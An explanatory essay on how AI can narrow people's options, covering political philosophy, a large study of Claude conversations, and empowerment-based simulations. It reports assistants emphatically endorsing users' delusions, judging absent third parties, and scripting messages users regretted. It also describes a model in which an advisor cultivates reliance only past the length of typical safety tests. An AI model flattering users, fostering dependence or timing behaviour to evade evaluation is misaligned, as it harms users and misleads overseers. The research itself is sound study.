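# Structural disempowerment through AI: how AI can narrow the range of actions open to people

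## What it means for AI to narrow people's options

Structural disempowerment through AI is a loss of options that people suffer when AI changes conditions they share with others, such as markets, institutions, rules and technology they can't avoid. It differs from the more familiar worry that an AI system will mislead or manipulate the person using it. For example, if a tax office hands its appeals to software, a shopkeeper may no longer be able to argue with an official about her tax bill, even if she has never used a chatbot. Philosophers and lawyers have studied similar losses for decades, mostly in housing, work and discrimination. Research on how AI causes them is much newer. Some of it rests on measurements and some on simulations, while other claims are so far only predictions.

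The question in its present form comes from the conclusion of *Who's in Charge?*. For that study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that it might disempower its users. They measured what they call *situational disempowerment*. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In the conclusion, they call for research on users who disempower other people through AI, and on "more structural forms of disempowerment", in which AI narrows the range of actions available to people.

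They had left this out on purpose. Privacy restrictions limited them to single chat transcripts, so they asked what it means to be empowered within a given situation, such as that of a prisoner, a millionaire or a patient facing a life-threatening diagnosis. Each can understand or misunderstand their circumstances, and can act on their own values or someone else's. A prisoner who sees his position clearly and acts on his own values does well on this measure. The approach is sensible for studying transcripts, but it takes the limits of each person's situation as given.

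In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could persuade her that the forest is degraded scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that fails to express her position. Suppose instead that none of this happens. She knows the forest, cares about it and writes her own comment, but the council has stopped reading comments. She has lost her say in the decision even though her beliefs, values and actions have not been distorted.

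### Options and option sets

An *option* is an action a person could take, with a real chance of its having the intended effect. By this definition, the woman in the forest example has lost an option even though she can still type a comment and press send, because the comment no longer has a real chance of achieving what she intends. There is no sharp line for how large a chance counts as real, and an appeal that succeeds one time in fifty is a borderline case. An *option set* is all the options a person has in a given matter at a given time, so the same person may have many ways to borrow money but hardly any way to contest a refusal.

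In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) defines a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, together exhaust the possibilities, and are each up to the person to realise or not. He counts two ways of doing something as one option if no difference between them matters to the person or by convention. Someone who wants to air a view in a newspaper, for example, will not usually care whether the letter goes by post or by email, so the two are one option. This rule is relevant to AI because much of what AI changes is the form in which a service arrives. A customer who wants her account balance probably has the same option whether a clerk or a program reads it out, but a customer who wants to talk someone into making an exception may not have the same option with a program as with a clerk.

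*Interactional disempowerment* is a loss of power that arises in dealings between identifiable parties, such as an AI assistant and its user. *Structural disempowerment* is a narrowing of people's option sets that comes from shared conditions (markets, institutions, rules, technology). It can happen even if no single dealing involves a wrong.

### Power over a person, and power without anyone who holds it

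It would be neat if interactional disempowerment were always about beliefs and structural disempowerment always about options. It isn't so, and Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, shows why. For Alice to have power over Bob, on Lazar's account, she must at a minimum be able to get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can go about it in three ways:

- She can act on his prospects, meaning whatever makes his life go better or worse. Breaking his arm is an exercise of power over him all by itself.
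- She can change his options. Suppose she works for a rival firm and wants his company's secrets. If she threatens to have his arm broken unless he talks, he can no longer stay silent and unharmed. If she hacks his computer so that his emails go straight to her server, she has changed his options without a threat.
- She can change his beliefs and desires, for example by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society at large.

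Lazar finds that the use of AI affects people's prospects, beliefs and options. It affects their prospects when public bodies and companies use it to help decide who gets housing, a visa, a loan or bail. Search and recommendation systems influence what people believe. Options change through what legal scholars call technological management, where the designer of a system makes an unwanted act impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. A small example is an image generator that blocks requests to draw a celebrity's face.

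Situational disempowerment mostly concerns beliefs and desires, but it can also remove options, as when Alice threatens Bob. That loss isn't structural, because it arises between two identifiable people. What a person loses is a separate question from where the loss comes from. One party can remove an option through a threat, a lock or a refusal, but options can also disappear through the combined behaviour of many parties.

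People disagree about whether "power" is the right word for the second kind of case. Lazar uses "social structures" to mean, roughly, networks of roles, relationships, incentives, norms and shared beliefs that emerge from human interaction and shape what happens to people in regular ways. He grants that their effects can look just like the effects of somebody's power, but he reserves the word for relations between agents. His reason is that other concepts can describe how structures affect people's opportunities, while no other concept describes one agent's hold over another. This choice is reasonable, and it is compatible with the idea of structural disempowerment because Lazar also distinguishes *power over* someone from *power to* do something. A person who loses an option has less power to do something, whether or not anyone exercised power over her to cause the loss.

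The dispute about words reflects two approaches to judging a social practice. The interactional approach examines whether any party to the practice has wronged another, while the structural approach examines how the arrangement that grows out of their dealings distributes power, knowledge and resources. For hiring software, an interactional audit would check whether the program treated each applicant fairly. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, thinks this captures too little. A fairness metric may even out who gets the job at one moment, but only among people who already had the means to apply. A hiring decision also affects everything that having a job makes possible, so it shouldn't be treated as a decision about employment alone. Evaluators can use both approaches, and a program may pass both tests, fail both, or pass only one.

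### Sandy's search for a flat

The standard example of a structural loss doesn't involve AI. It comes from *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a lecture the political theorist Iris Marion Young gave at the University of Kansas in 2003.

Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her run-down building in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums, so she has to leave. She rides buses for more than three hours a day to get to and from work, so she decides to look for something closer. An agent listens to her, searches diligently and goes out of his way to arrange viewings. Most housing near the mall is single-family homes, and the few flats are expensive. The suburban flats she can afford are mostly on the far side of the city, so she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. She applies for a housing subsidy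 and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job, where the children will have the bedroom and she will sleep in the living room. Then the landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. She can't pay it because her savings went into the car, and she now faces homelessness.

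Everyone in the story acts within accepted rules, and some of them are kind, but Young argues that Sandy still suffers an injustice with social causes. Sandy isn't at fault, since she works steadily and does what people expect of her. Nor is her situation just bad luck, because anyone could predict a shortage of decent cheap housing in a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit building. Renters, buyers, lenders, brokers, developers, regulators and transport planners all contribute by doing their ordinary business, so there is no short list of culprits. Someone who buys a renovated flat downtown may know that such purchases push poorer tenants out, yet nobody can say that this purchase caused Sandy's landlord to sell.

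Young wants a theory of structure because so many people face "too limited and unsavory sets of options". In her account, structures exist only in people's actions and the physical results of past actions, such as the route of a motorway. She warns against picturing them as objects that block people's way. People act on the rules and resources they find, their actions combine into results that no one intended, and those results become the starting conditions for whoever acts next. This loop is why she thinks structures are hard to change.

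The labour lawyer Virginia Mantouvalou thinks such a loss may have a traceable cause, as she explains in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025). Young says little about the law in Sandy's case, and a closer look at the rules on eviction and welfare might well reveal a major cause. Mantouvalou gives the example of Toni, a British care worker who gets irregular hours through an employment agency and no pay for travel between clients. Toni claims benefits while she looks for steadier work, but the benefit rules require her to apply for agency jobs or lose the money. No employer breaks the law, but a few specific rules written by a legislature do much to trap her in insecure work. Mantouvalou calls this structural injustice "state-mediated". The point also applies to AI, where somebody may be able to put things right even if nobody did wrong.

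### Individual, collective and societal harm

Sandy's case shows how an individual can lose without a wrongdoer. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguishes three kinds of AI harm by who bears them. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha 2021) illustrates all three with a facial recognition system that works worse on people of colour. If its use leads to discrimination against an identifiable person, that person suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of the harms to all the people of colour whom the operator subjects to the system, who may be strangers to one another. *Societal harm* is harm to an interest of society at large. Everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not the system scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha holds that this interest is more than the sum of individual interests, and draws conclusions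 from it about who should be able to bring a legal challenge.

Her categories only partly overlap with structural disempowerment. She defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, so anything that counts as a harm is wrong by definition. Structural disempowerment is narrower, because it concerns only options, and more neutral, because it leaves open whether losing them is wrong.

### Ten banks

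In a hypothetical town, ten banks each have staff at a counter. One bank replaces its counter staff with an AI agent that is polite and honest and makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did. Customers who would rather deal with a person move to one of the other nine. Then a second bank does the same, then a third. The banks that still have staff take on the slow and awkward cases, which raises their costs and gives each of them another reason to switch. Eventually only one bank has counter staff, and when it switches too, nobody in town can deal with a person about their money.

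After the tenth change, people in the town can no longer do something they could do before, including people who have never used an AI system and had arranged their affairs to avoid using one. Yet the agents told customers the truth, pressed no values on them and carried out their instructions. Applying the measure of Sharma and colleagues to every one of these conversations would turn up nothing to record. No bank deceived anyone or broke a law, and the tenth bank did exactly what the first had done.

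Written out as an argument, the reasoning runs like this:

1. How much power a person has in a matter depends on which options she has, as well as on how well she judges and chooses among them.
2. Which options she has depends on what many other people and organisations do.
3. Each of those others can make a change that costs people little while the rest stay as they are, and the changes together can remove an option entirely.
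4. So people can lose an option although nothing goes wrong in any dealing they have.
5. Anyone who inspects dealings one at a time will miss that loss.

Few people would deny steps 1 and 2. The prisoner example shows that step 1 is true, because a prisoner can do less than a free man however clearly he thinks. The argument depends mainly on step 3, and the bank example shows only that this step is possible. Finding out whether AI does this anywhere, and to options that matter, requires evidence from real cases, which an invented town can't provide.

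Whether customers lose an option also depends on what they wanted from the counter. Under Pettit's rule for telling options apart, those who came for their balance or a transfer have lost nothing, because they still have the same option in another form. But a widower whose late wife's papers spell her name two ways wants someone with the discretion to look at him and the documents and accept the discrepancy. If the AI agent has that discretion and uses it as a sensible clerk would, he has arguably kept his option too; otherwise, he has lost it. Some customers simply care about talking to a human being, and under Pettit's rule that is enough to make it a separate option for them.

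### Three objections

A sceptic who says that a structural loss is only the sum of individual losses, such as the widower's and his neighbour's, is partly right, because options belong to people and there is no structural disempowerment unless someone has lost one. But the total depends on what is added up. Adding up everything that went wrong in the customers' conversations gives zero, because nothing did. Adding up the effects of the banks' decisions, studied one by one, is hardly better. Suppose a researcher examines each bank's change on the assumption that the other nine keep their staff. Each time she finds a trivial effect, a slightly longer walk to the next counter, and ten trivial effects make a small total. Yet once all ten banks have changed, the option is gone. Her method misses this because the effect of each change depends on how many others have already happened.

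Smuha would add that society itself has an interest at stake, perhaps in a banking system where a person is accountable for a refusal. That may be true, but it is more contestable, and someone who believes that only individuals have interests can still accept all five steps of the argument.

Another objection is that AI also gives people options, so only the net change matters. The town's customers can now bank at three in the morning, in any language, without leaving home. Lazar expects language models to radically widen people's agency even if only a tenth of the current experiments with them succeed, and he sees particular promise for people who can't afford professional advice. This objection defeats any blanket claim that AI narrows people's options. Many customers probably have better options than they did before.

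It is a weaker objection to a claim about a particular option and particular people. A net figure requires a common unit, and it isn't clear what unit could measure both a night-time transfer and a hearing for the widower. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. The night-shift nurse's gain does nothing for the widower, who loses. Lazar himself notes that the power AI provides tends to go to those who already have advantages. A positive balance also doesn't show that the gain required the loss. The banks could have introduced the agents and kept one clerk between them. A comparison between "before" and "after" leaves out that third arrangement, so every claim of loss needs to state its *baseline*, the situation against which the loss is judged.

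The third objection is that many restrictions are justified. Laws against dumping waste in rivers remove an option. So does an example Lazar mentions, the four-foot boundary that Meta put around avatars in its virtual world to stop users from invading one another's space. Pettit builds such restrictions into his account of the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. The law has to specify these liberties so that everyone can exercise them at the same time, which requires ruling some things out.

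All of that seems correct. Saying that people have lost an option describes a change, and whether the change is bad is a separate judgment, which seems to depend on how much the option mattered and how it was lost. Pettit's examples of basic liberties include managing one's own affairs, gaining access to material resources and entering contracts. Banking involves all of these, whereas few people's lives got worse when they could no longer send a telegram. As for how an option is lost, a legislature that bans dumping has at least made the decision in public, and people who dislike the ban know whom to oppose, but nobody decided that the town should have no human bankers. A loss that nobody decided on can still be harmless or worthwhile, but no one has yet weighed whether it is.

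### Having fewer options, choosing fewer, and holding them at someone's discretion

Two other conditions resemble a loss of options closely enough to confuse the evidence.

A customer who passes a staffed bank counter every day but always uses the app still has the option of using the counter. Figures showing that people deal with AI more and with each other less are therefore weak evidence of disempowerment, since they could come from a town where people are happy using the app or from one with no counters left. But if most customers freely stop using the counter, the bank will close it, and those who still need it will lose that option. Sharma and colleagues do not count deskilling as disempowerment in itself, and give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. That seems right as long as the GPS works. But a person who could no longer write a letter of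 complaint without an assistant would be unable to write one whenever the assistant was unavailable.

The other concept easily mistaken for a narrowing of options is *domination*, the central idea of the republican tradition in political philosophy. In Pettit's account, an agent interferes with a person by removing one of her options, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated when she has to live with another agent's power to interfere more or less at will, even if that agent never uses it. His example is an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about the government. At election time the boss lets everyone speak as they please. The employee then has all her options and speaks freely, but only because her boss permits it.

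Domination and the loss of options can occur separately. The employee is dominated but has lost no options so far. The widower lost an option when the tenth bank made its change, but it isn't obvious that anyone dominates him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate, and Pettit adds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power. Ten banks that each responded to their own costs do not make up an agent. While all ten have counters, no single bank has much hold over people who need a clerk. Once only one counter is left, those people depend on what that bank decides, so their access to a clerk is much less secure even though they still have it.

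Some philosophers would resist such a clean separation. Republican philosophers usually hold that a mugger with a gun dominates his victim. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) argues that this view rests on a misleading account of domination, one that considers only the interaction between the two people. As Maas (2025) explains Gädeke's view in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a mugger who risks arrest is merely seizing an opportunity, and domination occurs when the victim's social standing means that no one will take her complaint seriously. Closing a park at night would reduce muggings but would not change her standing. Maas extends the discussion to automated decision systems in healthcare, the courts and public administration, which people cannot opt out of as they can with social media or gig work. She traces the problem to an economic order that lets developers release such systems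 with few restrictions.

If Gädeke and Maas are right, domination also has a structural form, and remedies aimed at one system at a time will not fix it. But a loss of options is easier to establish than domination. For example, one can often find out whether an office still answers letters without first deciding who, if anyone, dominates the people who write them.

### Four questions for the cases

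Four questions help to find out what has happened in actual cases and what anyone could do about it. We can try them first on the example of the town with ten banks.

1. *Which option do people lose, and which people lose it?* "Human contact" is too vague to check. "Getting a clerk to overlook a discrepancy in the paperwork" is an action with an intended effect, and it picks out the widower and leaves out the night-shift nurse.

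2. *Do people who don't use the AI system lose it too?* In the town they do. Where only users lose something, they may be able to protect themselves by stopping, and the loss is more likely to be interactional. Where non-users lose it as well, advice about using AI wisely won't help them.

3. *Could one party restore the option?* Any one of the ten banks could, by hiring a clerk. It would then attract the most time-consuming customers from the other nine and pay for them alone, so each bank has a reason to leave it to the rest. A regulator could require a counter of all ten, which is Mantouvalou's point about Toni. Sandy's position is harder, because no landlord, lender or planner could have fixed the housing market alone.

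4. *Can anyone reverse the loss, and how does the cost of doing so change with time?* A month after the last counter closes, the banks can call their clerks back. After fifteen years they will have sold the branches, the clerks will have retired, and the people who knew when to overlook a misspelt name will have trained no successors.

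## Harm inside a conversation: the study of 1.5 million Claude chats

Disempowerment is easiest to measure between one assistant and one user, because the transcript records most of their interaction. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, could study such transcripts at a scale that very few people outside the company could.

A person can fall short on any one part of Sharma and colleagues' definition (beliefs, value judgments or actions) without falling short on the others. The resident in the forest example may have accurate beliefs about the forest and judge its worth for herself, yet run short of time and submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates her position. By "values" they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. They don't treat deference as a harm in itself, since children defer to parents and some adults choose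 to defer to others.

### Potential and actualized disempowerment

The definition is hard to apply to a transcript because transcripts seldom show what the user values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the chance that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about his illness, so the potential is always there. It becomes disempowerment only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers his own interest.

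*Actualized* disempowerment requires some sign in the chat that a distortion took effect, such as the user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

A conversation can therefore rate high for disempowerment potential even if it did the user good. Someone who repeatedly asks whether to leave a violent partner, and gets a firm yes each time, has handed over a moral judgment but may also have got the right answer.

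### How they rated the chats

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233, about 7%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of potential. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a user's belief in a government plot counts as severe.

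Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, such as during an acute crisis. To protect privacy, the researchers used totals and machine-written summaries of similar chats instead of reading the conversations.

To check Opus's ratings, a human labeller rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus matched 74% exactly and came within one step on 96%. In a separate test on 5,000 chats, the screening model threw out about 12% of the chats that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

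Those results are decent for such subjective scales, but they don't show how accurately the method counts rare cases. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the whole sample, which is roughly 1,140 chats, or about 1% of those that passed the screen. If Opus wrongly gave the top rating to 1% of the harmless chats it read, those mistakes alone would produce nearly the whole figure, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The screen also misses some real cases, which lowers the count. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and it is safer to conclude that severe cases are rare than to rely on the count.

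The results also depend on how the questions are worded. Anthropic (2026) later let three outside research groups use the same tool to ask their own questions about Claude chats, and reported that a badly phrased question can produce misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original chats. One of the groups, at Stanford, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affected others or was hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe action distortion potential in about 0.9%. The two results are compatible, since the Stanford group also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of chats, but they show how much such figures depend on what counts as handing something over.

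### What they found

The rates below come from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe vulnerability appeared in about one chat in 300, more often than any type of severe distortion. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary) and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, the subject of about 40% of all chats. If the study's rate held for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000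 of them would have severe reality distortion potential.

In the reality cases, the assistant mostly agreed emphatically with what users already believed, for instance that relatives and intelligence services were stalking them or that they were prophets. It rarely invented facts. These conversations tended to escalate. In the value cases, it called partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave them. In the action cases, it often wrote complete scripts for romantic messages, some with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

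Users usually asked for this and accepted it with little resistance. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgment while Claude obliged. That fits the summaries, though "voluntarily" may overstate how freely someone in an acute crisis chooses. Both potential and actualized disempowerment were more common among more vulnerable users.

Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%. (The second figure slightly exceeds the rate of severe action distortion potential because the check also covered moderate cases.) Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages based on beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them kept those beliefs. Users who sent messages that Claude had written often regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't their own. Both rates are probably too low, since users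 who regret something later may never return to tell Claude.

Sharma and colleagues found no actualized value judgment distortion, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. They had no confirmed example to tune their classifier on, and people may not notice when their priorities shift. An experiment suggests that priorities can shift quite easily. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text. The assistants had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values. Even so, the people who talked to one gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points on a standard questionnaire. Their opinion of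 the assistant did not predict whose priorities shifted.

A rater would probably find nothing wrong in those transcripts. But the difference had nearly vanished by the next dilemma, and a change in what someone emphasises isn't necessarily inauthentic. Talking the problem over with a friend might have the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

### The rise over time and the approval ratings

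Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down to study the trend over time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

They decline to name a cause for the rise. It roughly coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model alone should cause a sudden jump. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain all of it, because rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant. Or, as models stopped failing at simple tasks, fewer people may have sent in complaints about such failures, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. If that last explanation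 is right, the trend reflects a change in who gives feedback and is weak evidence about Claude's users as a whole.

In the same data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to chats with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval was also above average in chats where a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average where a user had acted on a script and the chat showed signs of regret. People who rate chats aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less obliging answer to the same question. But if the potential for disempowerment had bothered users at the time, their ratings would probably have been lower.

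The finding matters because developers use human approval to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will favour. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the model, so this training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

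### Following people across conversations

Because the Claude study treats every chat as a separate case, it can't show how a habit develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,000 messages from 19 users whose chats showed signs of delusional thinking. These users had 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each, and the Claude study would have counted every one as a separate case. The users were chosen because something had gone wrong, so the paper can't show how common delusional spirals are, but it does show that a single chat may be a small part of one.

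A mathematical model gives a reason to care about the length of the relationship. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next by the rule

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With δ at zero and an η of 0.05, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice about half the time after 14 rounds and 90% of the time after 45. No single message does more than a twentieth of the possible damage.

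Oberman then supposes that the advisor earns approval in every round, and more of it from a user who relies on it. Building reliance loses the advisor a little approval at first and gains it more later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy changes from simply answering to cultivating reliance first when the session lengthens from fifteen rounds to sixteen, so a safety test that stops at fifteen would not detect any attempt to build reliance.

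These theorems are about an advisor that plans ahead, and they don't show that any chatbot does so. Oberman calls the rule for reliance a caricature, and the rule leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. But chatbots do show some behaviour that could build reliance. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the models passed only 1.7% of tests for avoiding messages that invite the user to keep talking, and 36.7% of tests for avoiding excessive flattery.

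Oberman also measures power differently from Sharma and colleagues, by what a person can still secure no matter what the advisor says. A driver who has followed an assistant's directions for a year and can no longer find the way alone has lost power by this measure, even if every direction was correct. This is close to losing an option, but it arises between one person and one assistant.

The company that runs an assistant can do a lot to reduce harms of this kind. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of about 38,000 chats in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship scenarios and tested them by having them continue real chats in which earlier versions had been sycophantic.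 In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as Opus 4.6. Other things changed between the two models, so the new training may not account for the whole drop. Sycophancy is also narrower than disempowerment. No one seems to have repeated Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million chats on another company's assistant yet, although they published their prompts for that purpose.

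Anthropic adds that transcripts can't show who people would have asked instead of Claude. Some users told Claude they had come because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Without Claude, they would have had no advice at all, but researchers learn this only when users mention it.

### What the measure leaves out

If the clear-sighted prisoner's prison closes its library and stops his phone calls, he still counts as just as situationally empowered as before, provided he understands both changes and keeps acting on his values within the options he has left. He also still counts as more empowered than a millionaire who wrongly believes, because a chatbot convinced him, that his family is plotting against him.

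The third part of the definition, actions that fit one's values, does not cover the prisoner's loss, even if he most values bringing up his daughter and can hardly do so from a cell. Another example from Sharma and colleagues shows why. Someone who values deep friendships may understand the people around her and invest in them consistently, yet live where distance or other people's priorities make such friendships hard to keep. They count her as empowered because their measure considers how she perceives, judges and responds, regardless of what her circumstances allow.

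This limit becomes a problem only if someone cites the low rates as evidence that AI leaves people's power mostly intact.

Other omissions come from the data. A landlord's programmer might ask Claude for code that rejects every applicant on housing benefit. If he shows no ill will, the screen will probably discard the chat as technical, and the rating scheme puts purely technical help under "none" anyway. If he says he wants to hurt people, the screen discards the chat as malicious. Either way, the study misses the effect on the applicants. A chat about a refused loan also can't show whether another lender would have approved it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that distorted judgment could spread into the wider economy through teams of people and AI, but single transcripts can't test that.

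Some of the conversations are about people who take no part in them. Reality distortion potential most often concerned what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If a woman leaves her boyfriend after Claude calls him a narcissist, the study would rate only what the exchange may have done to her. The boyfriend had no chance to give his side, and he may never have used an AI system.

Remedies aimed at users have a similar reach. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes courses that, like a vaccine, expose people to small doses of an assistant's flattery and errors, so that they learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask a human expert. The idea is plausible, though Komissarov says nobody has tested it properly for AI. If it works, it might also help the boyfriend, because his partner would be slower to believe the assistant's verdict on him. It would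 not help the applicants on housing benefit, because the programmer got exactly what he asked for.

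## An assistant that helps one person at another's expense: the gridworld experiment

The boyfriend whom Claude called a narcissist appears in the chat log only as a topic, and the applicants on housing benefit don't appear at all. A simulation, by contrast, can track everyone in its world, including people the AI system isn't working for. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built one to study the *bystander*, a person affected by an AI system that is working for someone else. Their worlds are small grids with two simulated people and an assistant, so the results show what can happen and how, but don't measure any assistant now in use.

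### Influence in bits

To say that a bystander has lost control, the experiment needs a number for how much control he had. It uses a measure called *empowerment*, which comes from research on animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, noticed that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account have something in common: more of it means more options. They wanted one measure for all three. Counting the available actions won't do, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different days. So they borrowed an idea from the theory of communication and treated an agent's actions as a message and the later state of the world, as far as the agent can perceive it, as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the most information that can get through:

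E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the action or series of actions, S′ is the state some steps later, and p(a) is a way of choosing among the actions. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits of uncertainty, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one happened.

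Suppose a woman steps into a lift with four buttons and is equally likely to press any of them. If each button leads to a different floor, her choice fully determines where she ends up, and she has 2 bits of empowerment. If two buttons lead to one floor and two to another, she has 1 bit. If all four lead to the ground floor, she has 0 bits, although she can still press any button.

The formula uses a "max" because empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what she usually does. With three buttons for the ground floor and one for the roof, pressing at random gives only 0.81 bits. Pressing the roof button half the time gives the maximum, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

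So far, counting floors and taking the logarithm would have given the same answers. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that this shortcut always works if each action has exactly one result. It fails when chance or other people also affect the result. If the lift obeys the woman half the time and otherwise goes to a random floor, she can still reach any of the four floors, but she has less than a quarter of her former influence.

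| What the four buttons do | Floors she may end up on | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Each leads to its own floor | 4 | 2 bits |
| Two lead to one floor, two to another | 2 | 1 bit |
| All lead to the ground floor | 1 | 0 bits |
| The lift obeys half the time and otherwise picks a floor at random | 4 | 0.45 bits |
| The lift ignores the buttons and picks a floor at random | 4 | 0 bits |

A measure that counts only reachable states would give the first and last rows the same score. It would also miss the loss in the forest example. The council may keep approving some developments and rejecting others, so every outcome the resident could want remains possible, but none depends on what she writes.

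As Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, empowerment also ignores people's goals and their limited ability to work things out. If a prankster swaps the labels on the lift buttons, the woman still has 2 bits, since each button still leads reliably to one floor. But she can't get where she means to go until she works out the new arrangement. An option requires a real chance of the *intended* effect, so a person can lose options without losing any bits. If the door to an empty cupboard jams, her empowerment falls even though she has lost nothing she cares about.

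### Helping someone without knowing her goal

Ignoring a person's goals can also be an advantage, because an assistant that has to guess them may guess wrong. By giving her more control over her surroundings, it may be able to help her whatever she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"). They simulated a person stuck behind heavy blocks and an assistant that could move the blocks but couldn't see her goal.

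In one set-up, the person stood in the middle of the grid with a block on each side. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements always succeeded when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. It succeeded in 50% of trials when every square was a candidate, and in 55% when it had two candidates and neither was right. It usually failed by putting a block on the square she was trying to reach. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about her goal, and they stayed stuck until time ran out. An assistant that maximised her empowerment succeeded every time, but she needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the inference worked well. Real people landing a simulated spacecraft also did better with an assistant trained on a simplified measure of empowerment.

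The 2025 paper *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* extends the idea from grids to coding assistants. It describes a way to train an assistant so that the programmer's own actions have more influence on what happens next, without the assistant knowing what she intends to build. But this work and the experiments by Du and colleagues each involve one person and one assistant, so neither can show how the assistant affects anyone else.

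### Adding a bystander

Yang and colleagues added a second person, the bystander. The assistant works for the *user* and is rewarded only for her empowerment. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, in some grids after picking up a key. Neither reward depends on the other, and they can stand on the goal at the same time, so one can succeed without the other failing. Both people follow a fixed program that plans a path to the goal. The assistant starts with no skill and learns by trial and error over 250 rounds of training.

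The bystander counts as disempowered if his empowerment over a whole run is lower with the trained assistant than with a *reference assistant*, which acts at random in these experiments.

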